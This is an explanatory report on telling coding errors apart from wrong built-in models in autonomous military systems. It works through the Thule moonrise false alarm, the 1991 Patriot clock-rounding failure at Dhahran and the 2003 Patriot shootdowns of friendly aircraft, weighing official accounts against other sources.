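# Coding errors and wrong models in autonomous military systems: how the two failures differ and how each is found

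## What is the difference between a coding error and a wrong built-in model?

An autonomous weapon or vehicle responds to sensor data by following a program that people wrote beforehand. When it does the wrong thing, the program may contain a coding error that makes it behave differently from what its designers specified. Or the program may do exactly what they specified, but the designers relied on a wrong model of the world. The two faults require different tests and different repairs, and a long series of tests can rid a system of one while leaving the other in place. Computer scientists have argued about the difference since at least the 1980s, and one of their examples is a false alarm at a radar station in Greenland.

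### The moonrise alarm at Thule

The US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first station, at Thule, reached initial operating status around 1 October 1960. Its antennas sent out two flat fans of radar energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and a computer estimated the trajectory of whatever passed through them. On 5 October the moon rose through the fans. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the official Air Defense Command account, the display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to alarm level five, then the highest level. The echoes appeared in the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, in the upper one.

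According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radar pulses travelled some 240,000 miles to the moon and came back after 2.6 seconds, and on the screens they looked just like echoes from much nearer missiles. The radar was designed for a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance takes about three hundredths of a second. A radar measures distance by timing the echo, so the receivers presumably matched the late lunar echoes to more recent pulses and calculated a short distance.

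Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, credits the common sense of the officers who met to assess the threat, given that tensions were low and Khrushchev was in New York. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9 per cent and says that accounts of the reaction range from a calm check to near panic. Two official accounts, one by Ray and the other *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, record that the computer predicted no impact points and that NORAD treated the alarm as false. The official accounts probably deserve more weight on this point than Smith, who relied on newspaper stories as reported in a 1972 book, though a military command also has reasons to describe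 its own response as calm.

In 1985 the Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program is correct. Smith was mainly interested in whether the alarm would still have happened if someone had proved the 1960 program correct. He thought it very likely would have.

### Program, model and world

Smith starts from the observation that designers form a picture of the problem and then write the program in terms of that picture. He draws three boxes in a row, with the program on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. The *built-in model* is the set of assumptions about the world that the program depends on, such as what kinds of object exist, how they move and what the sensors report. The *specification* states what the program must do, in terms of the built-in model. In Smith's example of a milk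 round, "Visit every store once by the shortest total route" is the specification, and the list of streets and turns is the program.

A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Both are written in terms of the same model, so the proof checks the program against the model and can't show whether the model fits the world. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He shows how little it can guarantee with a specification that requires a program to take a number C and produce A and B such that A times B equals C. Someone writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification's author forgot to rule out trivial answers. If the author then rules out the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

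Smith found no comparable theory of the link between model and world. Logicians have a field called model theory, but it covers how sentences relate to a mathematical structure, not whether that structure resembles anything in the world.

A *coding error*, also called an implementation bug, is a fault that makes a program behave differently from its specification. A *wrong model* is a built-in model whose structure leaves out or misdescribes something that matters, so that a program that follows it correctly still fails. *Verification* means checking that the program meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that a system built to the specification does what people need in the real world. Smith interprets the Thule alarm as the result of a wrong model. A program that met a specification with no moon in it would have passed verification, and the alarm would still have sounded. He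 allows that proofs help indirectly, because trying to write one forces people to spell out the model, and they often notice mistakes as they do so. Someone might have thought of the moon at that stage, but the method would not have prompted them to.

An omission from a model doesn't by itself show that the designers were careless, because every model has to leave things out. A model of how patients absorb a drug includes their weight and ignores their taste in music, and a model that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world itself. Smith gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator, which would specify the temperature range, wattage and price, but whose writer wouldn't think to add that the refrigerator mustn't fling projectiles when the door opens. But a system that relies on a model acts in the real world, which includes the things the model omits. A radar pulse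 goes out into whatever is actually there, and traffic lights that detect cars by their metal work well until a bicycle arrives with too little iron to trigger them. An omission becomes a fault when the missing thing turns up and makes a difference, and designers can't always tell in advance which omissions those will be.

The BMEWS planners had considered false alarms, and according to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for the system to reject those caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The moon had been easy to ignore because earlier radars hardly reached it, but stronger transmitters made the omission serious. DDRE (1961), an assessment of missile defence by the Pentagon's research office, says that a radar echo from the moon had been a notable achievement a few years earlier, and that such echoes were now numerous and powerful. The trouble with satellites is more surprising,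 because the Air Force drew up its requirement within weeks of Sputnik's launch. By 1961 satellites and their fragments were setting off alarms at Thule and at the second station in Alaska, until engineers installed a modification that July.

*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a former Thule radar technician, complicates the diagnosis. It reports that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings of the lunar echoes did not fit the algorithms for a real threat, and that the number of echoes overloaded the computer. If so, the wrong assumption was more about how many echoes could arrive at once than about what kinds of object exist. And if the specification covered that many echoes but the code mishandled them, the failure was a coding error. The memoir is weak evidence here, because McManus says the doors of Cheyenne Mountain closed for several hours, while Ray places NORAD's operations centre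 of that time at Ent Air Force Base. Either way, the label depends on what the specification required, so without that document the case is not fully settled.

### Which systems count as autonomous

BMEWS only gave warning. People at NORAD noticed that no impact predictions followed the alarm, and they did nothing drastic. They were in effect a check on the model, since they could use knowledge that nobody had put into it.

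In this report, "autonomous" systems are machines that act on their own, with a person supervising at most. They include air-defence batteries that, in automatic mode, select and engage targets faster than an operator could, such as the Patriot battery that missed an incoming missile in 1991 because of a coding error. They also include uncrewed aircraft and boats that navigate and react by themselves. For studying faults, self-driving cars belong in the same group. Some of these systems use a *learned model*, a built-in model that nobody wrote down because training fitted it to data, as in a neural network. In all of these systems, human knowledge is less likely to stop a wrong model from causing harm. Smith had this worry about proposals to let computers make launch decisions within seconds.

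### Parameter errors, hardware faults and operator mistakes

Other kinds of failure look similar from outside. One is a *parameter error*, a wrong number in a model whose structure is sound, such as a wrong weight for an aircraft. In the drug example, suppose the model makes absorption proportional to body weight. If that is true of the drug but someone has entered the wrong constant, this is a parameter error, and correcting the number fixes it. If absorption also depends on age, no constant will be right for everybody, and the model is wrong.

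In a hardware fault, the equipment fails to carry out the program. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's routine messages to other commands, which normally reported "000" missiles launched, began to show a 2 in place of some of the zeros. First 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the Pentagon blamed both a failed chip worth 46 cents and "faulty message design", so this was not purely a hardware fault.

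An operator mistake occurs when the program, model and hardware all work but a person uses them wrongly. The usual example, which Smith repeats, is the alarm of 9 November 1979, when somebody supposedly loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a live NORAD computer. The National Security Archive disputes this story, and the operator may have been blameless. By the Archive's account, test software that simulated an attack got into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later conceded that the exact failure could not be replicated.

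Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, separates these categories by changing how requirements are worded. Instead of requiring that the system do P, one requires that "either the hardware has failed or the system does P". If a system meets this weaker requirement but doesn't do P, the fault is in the hardware, not the program. For operators, he makes the requirement conditional, so that the system must do P if the operator behaves as specified. He finds no similar device for mistakes in the requirements themselves, which state what the system is supposed to do. A wrong model causes failures through such mistakes.

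### What differs in practice

A *test oracle* is what a tester uses to determine the correct output. For coding errors, the oracle can be the specification or a *reference implementation*, which is a second program written separately to the same specification. Testers run both programs on the same inputs and look for disagreements. This comparison is usually informative, although separate programmers sometimes make the same mistake. It can't reveal a wrong model, because the bad assumption is in the specification and both programs inherit it. If Smith is right about the cause of the BMEWS false alarm, ten programs written independently to the BMEWS specification would all have raised the alarm at moonrise.

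The oracle for a wrong model, meaning the reference it is checked against, has to come from the world, such as an independent measurement or a person who goes outside and sees the moon. The system can supply part of it through the *residual*, the difference between what the system predicted and what its sensors then measured. Residuals that are consistently in the same direction suggest that the model lacks something, but a wrong parameter or a coding error can produce the same pattern.

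Coding errors and wrong-model failures both recur under identical conditions, unlike many hardware faults. Four days after the first alarm of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again under test. The error itself had returned on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause, according to a Senate report cited by the National Security Archive. Repeating a coding error requires the same inputs and the same internal state of the computer, including its memory, its clock and the order in which its tasks ran, whereas repeating a wrong-model failure requires the same situation in the world or a recording of it. A simulation may well omit that situation. McManus mentions countless simulated attacks run to test the system, but the alarm would never have occurred in a simulated sky without a moon.

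Smith goes further, claiming that simulations test only the link between program and model. That seems too strong, since a simulator built by other people from measured data can contain things the designers forgot. But the warning is fair for simulators that share the designers' assumptions. The alternative is an *operational test*, a trial of the complete system with its intended users in conditions meant to resemble real use. Thule accidentally went through something like one when the alarm came in the station's first week, while the contractor still had months of calibration and checks ahead.

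Coding errors and wrong models also need different repairs. A programmer can remove a coding error without changing the specification. With a wrong model, someone must first find out what is missing, and the remedy need not involve the program. RCA, the contractor for BMEWS, added a device to the receivers that the technicians called the Moon Gater. They switched it on when the forecast showed a moonrise in one of the radar's sectors, and it shifted the receiver frequency every second and a half to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. Satellites needed a separate modification. Other false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas and from signal generators used for maintenance. The engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. These measures left the model unchanged and made the surroundings match it, which works if the operator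 controls the surroundings, but in wartime the operator usually doesn't control them.

### Can a specification keep the two apart?

All of this relies on the specification as a dividing line. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defended that line in 1989, in a passage that Jackson quotes and attacks in *Engineering and Software Engineering*. Dijkstra wanted the specification to act as a "firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether we would like to have a machine that meets the specification, and we find out through psychology and experiment. The "correctness problem" is how to design such a machine, and we solve it by manipulating symbols. The first problem corresponds roughly to validation and the second to verification.

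Jackson thinks the firewall is incomplete for every kind of program. Even a program to print the first thousand primes needs an author who already knows what a prime is, and the specification tacitly depends on that knowledge. The problem is worse for machines that act in the physical world, because control passes back and forth between the software and its surroundings. Two parts of a program can affect each other through the world without exchanging any data. For example, one routine banks an aircraft, and another reads an altitude that has changed as a result. Jackson concludes that no intelligible formal specification can cleanly separate the software's behaviour from that of its surroundings. He also thinks that most software failures have causes other than programming errors in the narrow sense.

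If he is right, some failures of an uncrewed aircraft have no definite classification, because the specification doesn't cover the point or relies on knowledge it leaves unstated. That is plausible for many cases but harder to accept for all of them. A specification can include its assumptions about the surroundings as conditions, as Ladkin does for operators, and Ladkin notes that parts of the Airbus A320's crew manual exist in formal notation. Even a specification that is far from a complete firewall can settle whether a given routine should have returned the altitude in feet.

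Ladkin objects that Smith's argument works only if every program rests on a facsimile of the world, as a wind-tunnel model is a facsimile of an aircraft, and some programs do not. A program that computes the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers is about the numbers themselves, and one can check its specification directly against arithmetic. Drawing on Bishop Berkeley's criticism of Locke, he adds that people can tell whether a model resembles its object only if they have some access to the object itself. If they do, they may sometimes be able to describe it in the specification without a facsimile. Leaving details out also need not distort a description, since "My jacket is red" stays true whether or not one mentions the pockets.

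These points refute the claim that no system can ever be proven to do what its users intend, but they help much less with a weapon. The jacket sentence is about one jacket, whereas a warning system needs a rule such as "whatever gives echoes like these is a missile". That rule covers everything that might ever appear, so failing to account for the moon makes it false. Ladkin lists the missile early-warning system among the cases where we may be unable to establish exactly whether a system's function matches its users' intentions, and he calls requirements the logical weak point. His position on military systems is therefore fairly close to Smith's.

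The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle, because a proof is about an abstract object and a computer is a physical one. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that all of physics has the same gap between mathematics and physical objects. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test whether the interface is what they intended, which is a form of validation.

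Paulson reads the record as showing that people do not find bugs in verified code. In the CompCert compiler, for example, the bugs researchers found were in the unverified parts. This is good evidence that proof works against coding errors, at least in programs small and stable enough to verify. Proof would not have helped at Thule, if Smith is right about the cause, because a program with no coding errors would have sent NORAD the same alarm.

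## How did a coding error make a Patriot battery miss a missile in 1991?

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Six batteries of Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence system, protected the area's airfields and ports. Alpha Battery, which protected the air base, was running but did not fire. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, whether software was to blame. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer converted clock time. After 100 hours of running, the converted time was wrong by about a third of a second.

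### How Patriot follows a missile

A Patriot battery has one ground radar, eight launchers and a control station whose computer tracks targets. Operators tell the computer what type of target to intercept, such as aircraft or ballistic missiles. The radar first searches its whole beam, and the computer picks out any object with the characteristics of a Scud. The computer then uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object should appear next. It sets a limited region called the *range gate* around that point, and from then on it processes only echoes from inside the gate. If an object appears there, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and keeps tracking it.

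The gate saves the computer a lot of work, and the Patriot computer of 1991 was a 1970s design with limited precision. But the method works only if the prediction is nearly right. *The Patriot Missile Failure* (Squair, 2015), a post to a system safety mailing list, explains that once the gate has drifted past a certain threshold, the echo no longer matches the track and the radar drops it. The missile is still in the beam and reflecting the pulses, but the computer discards the echoes.

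The predicted distance is the velocity multiplied by the elapsed time. An error in the elapsed time therefore moves the gate by that error times the target's speed, so an error that hardly matters for an aircraft can be serious for a Scud, which is much faster.

### A tenth of a second in binary

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. After 100 hours the count was 3.6 million, which fits in the computer's 24-bit registers, so it was still exact. To use the count with a velocity, the program had to convert it to seconds, which it did by multiplying by 0.1.

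One tenth has no finite binary form. It comes out as 0.000110011001100…, with the group 0011 repeating for ever, much as a third comes out as 0.333… in decimal. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked backwards from GAO's figures. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), they fit a program that kept the first 23 binary digits after the point and cut off the rest. The stored value was then too small by one part in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million:

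0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds lost per tick

3,600,000 ticks × 0.00000009537 seconds ≈ 0.3433 seconds lost in 100 hours

The program stored the product in a pair of registers and converted it to a 48-bit number, but the extra digits couldn't restore those already cut from the constant. Rounding the constant to the nearest available value instead would have made the error a quarter as large.

GAO lists the resulting shift of the range gate for various running times. The last column below shows the shift recalculated with the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere in the report, Mach 5 or 3,750 miles per hour.

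| Hours running | Clock ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The two columns are inconsistent because a shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, while 3,750 miles per hour is only 1,676 metres per second. The higher speed is probably the better one to use here, because *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by a group of physicists (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), gives 2.0 kilometres per second as typical of a Scud at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres. Either shift would have put the gate well away from the missile, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome.

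### Why the errors did not cancel

Skeel noticed that this arithmetic doesn't explain the failure by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. If the program converts both times with the same shortened constant, both come out about a third of a second too early, and subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For two pulses one second apart in the hundredth hour, the calculated interval would be too short by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

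He learned from further inquiries that the Army had modified the software several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with fast ballistic missiles. The original software was about twenty years old and written in assembly language. At least one modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the call in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a time produced by the old conversion from one produced by the new. In the example, the first pulse would be timed at 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000, and the second at the correct 360,001. The calculated interval would be 1.3433 seconds instead of 1, which would put the gate 687 metres too far along the Scud's path.

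Skeel does not name the people who told him this, and GAO does not mention the subroutine, so this part of the explanation has weaker support than the arithmetic. But it explains why the errors did not cancel, which the short constant alone does not. It also makes sense of an Army report quoted in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which played down the problem because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". As long as every conversion used the same constant, the errors would have nearly cancelled, leaving almost no tracking problem to notice.

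The damage came from the missing calls to the subroutine. The stored constant was also wrong, which makes the failure look like a parameter error, but using the same wrong number throughout would have done no noticeable harm. The people who added the subroutine presumably meant the tracking calculation to use it for every time value. If so, the program did not do what they had specified, and the failure was a coding error. Some engineers also see a fault in the choice of clock time as the parameter. *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) argues that causal analysis alone can't settle which of the two faults mattered more.

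### How the Army found the fault and fixed it too late

The first evidence came from Israel, which also had Patriots. The system had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against using portable ones because they thought a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received their data on 11 February. The data showed a residual that was linked to running time. After eight consecutive hours of running, the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent.

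Project office officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. The shift is proportional to running time, so 20 per cent after eight hours means 50 per cent after about twenty. Anyone with the Israeli data could have calculated this in February, but according to GAO the Army did not use the data to determine how long a battery could safely run. These percentages and the distances in the table imply a gate about 275 metres deep. By the hundredth hour, the gate's centre would have been two and a half times that depth away from the missile.

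The officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. The Army had designed Patriot to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. In the Gulf, it mostly guarded bases and cities from fixed positions. The project office still wrote a correction and included it in the software it released on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Alpha Battery's computer had been running for 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February, so its last restart must have been at about the time of that warning.

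A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every few hours would have kept the gate close to the target without new software. Installing a new software version put a battery out of action for at least one to two hours, and the Army issued six versions during the conflict.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. An Associated Press story in the Seattle Times, based on internal Army documents, reports that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not installed in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape took two days to get from its point of arrival to Dhahran. The story also says that the Army sent crews no alert, whereas GAO describes a warning sent on 21 February, though one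 that was not much use to crews because it gave no number of hours. GAO's account is probably more reliable, as its investigators had longer to work and interviewed the officials concerned.

*Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, attributes the failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. That seems too strong, because the Army's own project office had the Israeli data two weeks before the attack and could have told every crew to restart the system every eight hours.

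Nobody had recorded what Alpha Battery's computer did that night, so Army investigators concluded that the exact reason for the failure would never be known for sure. They called the software fault the most likely explanation. GAO's staff examined the assembly-language programs, including the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy, and redid the key calculations behind the correction. The case is strong even without a recording, because the error was in the code and the battery had been running five times as long as it took to lose a Scud. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, also saw on a monitor in his bunker that Alpha's radar wasn't tracking the Scud as it came within about 20 miles of the air base, less than half a minute's flight away.

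### What the failure looks like in a test

The error grows in proportion to running time and disappears when the computer restarts. One minute after a restart it would move the gate by about 11 centimetres, and after ten minutes by a little over a metre. Testers often restart a computer before each trial so that every trial begins in the same state, and in short trials this would have hidden the fault.

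Once engineers suspect the clock, however, they can easily reproduce the fault on a bench. They can set the clock count to 3.6 million instead of waiting four days, feed in a simulated missile track and compare the centre of the gate with the position of the target. Every Patriot with the same software should produce the same result, unlike NORAD's suspect chip of 1980.

The exact size of the error is better evidence that the cause is in the program than its growth over time, since a sensor can also drift as it warms up. Skeel divided GAO's time errors by the running times and got very nearly 2⁻²⁰ for both eight and 100 hours. Computers that cut off binary digits produce errors of that form, and a worn part would match it only by coincidence.

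Unlike the coding error, a wrong model of how Scuds fly would have misplaced the gate as badly in the first minute as in the hundredth hour, and restarting the computer would not have helped. GAO reports that Patriot underwent an endurance test after the war to make sure that long running times caused no other problems.

### Would a correct range gate have stopped the Scud?

With a correct gate, Alpha Battery would probably have tracked the Scud and fired at it, but it is much less clear whether the battery would have destroyed the warhead. Iraq had doubled the missile's range by lengthening its fuel tanks and making its warhead lighter, and the modified missile usually broke up on the way down. Sullivan and colleagues describe a warhead section followed by a stream of debris, with some warheads spiralling as they fell. Patriot's warhead throws out pellets and has to explode within about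 5 to 10 metres of the target.

According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, crews fired at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war at debris or false targets. The computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance.

The Army lowered its claimed success rate for Patriot as outsiders examined it. Sullivan and colleagues list official figures of 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992. In September 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, that the warhead was destroyed in about 9 per cent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. The House committee thought a strong case could be made that Patriots had hit only 9 per cent of the warheads,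 but conceded that the true figure might be higher. It may well be, because some Patriots could have hit without leaving proof. Recorders on the US batteries would have narrowed the range of estimates.

Television footage became the main substitute. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told the committee that in roughly 25 filmed attempts, all but two to four Patriots had missed by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman, a defence analyst, objected that a Scud moves on between the explosion and the next video frame, so even a clean interception looks late. Sullivan and colleagues calculated that a Scud covers about 70 metres between frames at interception height, too little to explain misses of several hundred metres. They accepted that nobody can read an exact miss distance off a video, but found most of the objections to Postol's analysis weak. One of the six had reservations about whether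 the bright object in the footage was the warhead. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman replied at length in the same journal in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999).

The Army claimed in April 1992 that Patriot had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia. If that is right, a correct range gate would have given the soldiers in the barracks a fair chance, but Alpha Battery would most likely have fired and missed if the true rate was nearer 9 per cent.

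## What does a wrong model look like when the program runs as designed?

The US Army used Patriot against Iraq again in 2003, and the system did much better against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Crews engaged all nine, and the board rated eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot missiles also destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing all three people aboard. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

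Patriot's computer applied its criteria for recognising a missile to the Tornado, and the returning aircraft met them. The British investigation of the loss lists no malfunction like the 1991 coding error, which put the range gate in the wrong place.

### How the Tornado met the criteria for a missile

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, describes what happened next. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, coming directly towards them. Such a missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so a radar crew that sees one approaching is probably its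 target. The crew sent an electronic challenge, received no reply and fired. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres.

Patriot crews had no orders to attack aircraft in this war. According to the Defense Science Board, the system's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The computer's classification of the target therefore determined what the crew could do. They would have had no obvious reason to fire if it had shown an aircraft symbol, but it showed a missile symbol, so the rules of engagement allowed them to launch in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that they had complied with the rules.

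The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and ZG710 met them as soon as it began its descent. The Ministry of Defence gives no speeds or angles, but a jet descending towards an air base could resemble a missile fired at a radar if the radar stands near the jet's approach path, because both approach the radar fast and from above.

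The criteria probably had two faults, one in their parameters and one in the structure of the model. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Someone could have narrowed the permitted ranges of speed and descent without changing the structure of the program, and this might well have excluded the Tornado, ZG710. But the board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. It resembled a missile only briefly, and tighter limits would not necessarily rule out every brief resemblance. The structural fault was that the criteria made no allowance for a friendly aircraft that came down towards a battery without answering its challenge. The program would label any such object a missile, much as the Thule computer had no way to label the moon.

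### What the Tornado's silence meant

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio challenge to an aircraft and identifies it as friendly if its transponder sends back the correct coded reply. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code. Patriot's criteria treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, which is safe only if friendly transponders nearly always work.

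ZG710's ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. Yet the board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. It ruled out that the navigator had switched the equipment off. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and some power supply failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The airmen had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they didn't know they needed them. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

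The battery also had an IFF problem. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that its computer fired by itself. The broad criteria were in the computer with or without data links, so FlightGlobal seems wrong to attribute the misclassification to this isolation. The links would have shown the crew more of the airspace and given them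 a chance to realise that the computer was wrong. This crew had very little of the wider knowledge that NORAD's officers had during the moonrise alarm.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and he listed Patriot's criteria and rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The transponder explanation is true but incomplete, because transponders sometimes fail and a weapon that operates among thousands of friendly aircraft has to allow for that.

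The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The board's public summary gives no failure rate, but if only one sortie in a thousand had flown with a dead transponder, 41 friendly flights would have sent no reply. That is more than four times the number of ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. About 60 Patriot fire units were in the region, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. At one mistake per million, two or three million sightings would produce two or three mistakes.

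Patriot could be extremely reliable per sighting and still have a high error rate per engagement, since two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board thought its software, displays and procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack, in which the system has to run largely automatically and the operators have to trust it, and were a poor match for this war. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

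### The F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

The F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004) when a Patriot shot him down. The most detailed account of the shootdown comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had battery crews put their launchers on standby, apparently to allow time for a second look. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would leave until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

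Then the display showed a ballistic missile that wasn't there. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who wrote *Machine Failing*, adds that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when following the same aircraft. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the crews only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

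The program wrongly assumed that any track following a ballistic path belonged to a real object, which left out the effects of other Patriot radars nearby. The next step, classifying such a track as a ballistic missile, was reasonable. The breadth of the anti-radiation missile criteria played no part in the error. A better transponder probably would not have helped, because the computer was displaying an object that had no transponder to challenge.

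It is less certain here than in the Tornado case that the fault was a wrong model. If the software was specified to reject signals from neighbouring Patriots and didn't, the fault was a coding error. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. Ding considers the ghost tracks relatively unpredictable and hard to discover during development. That may be too generous, since an army with dozens of Patriot units was likely to station some close together.

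The standby procedure introduced another wrong assumption, this time a human one. With the computers in automatic mode, only the launcher's status could still keep a false track from causing a launch, so an order to get ready had become an order to fire. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, which Hawley calls hindsight bias. Hawley is probably right that the procedure was a trap, because it relied on a director remembering which mode each battery was in while a missile was apparently on its way.

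### Why nobody corrected the model before the war

Ding looks for the cause in Patriot's development before 2003. Raytheon, the main contractor, followed the waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, code and test. Operators give their views near the end, when the basic design has become too expensive to change. Software developed this way can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who use it. His best evidence is a quotation from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who says operational testing had revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training.

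This is a good explanation of why a known fault stayed in the system, but a weaker one of where the fault came from. Operators consulted at the start might have asked for broad criteria, because such criteria protect a crew against types of missile that nobody expected the enemy to have.

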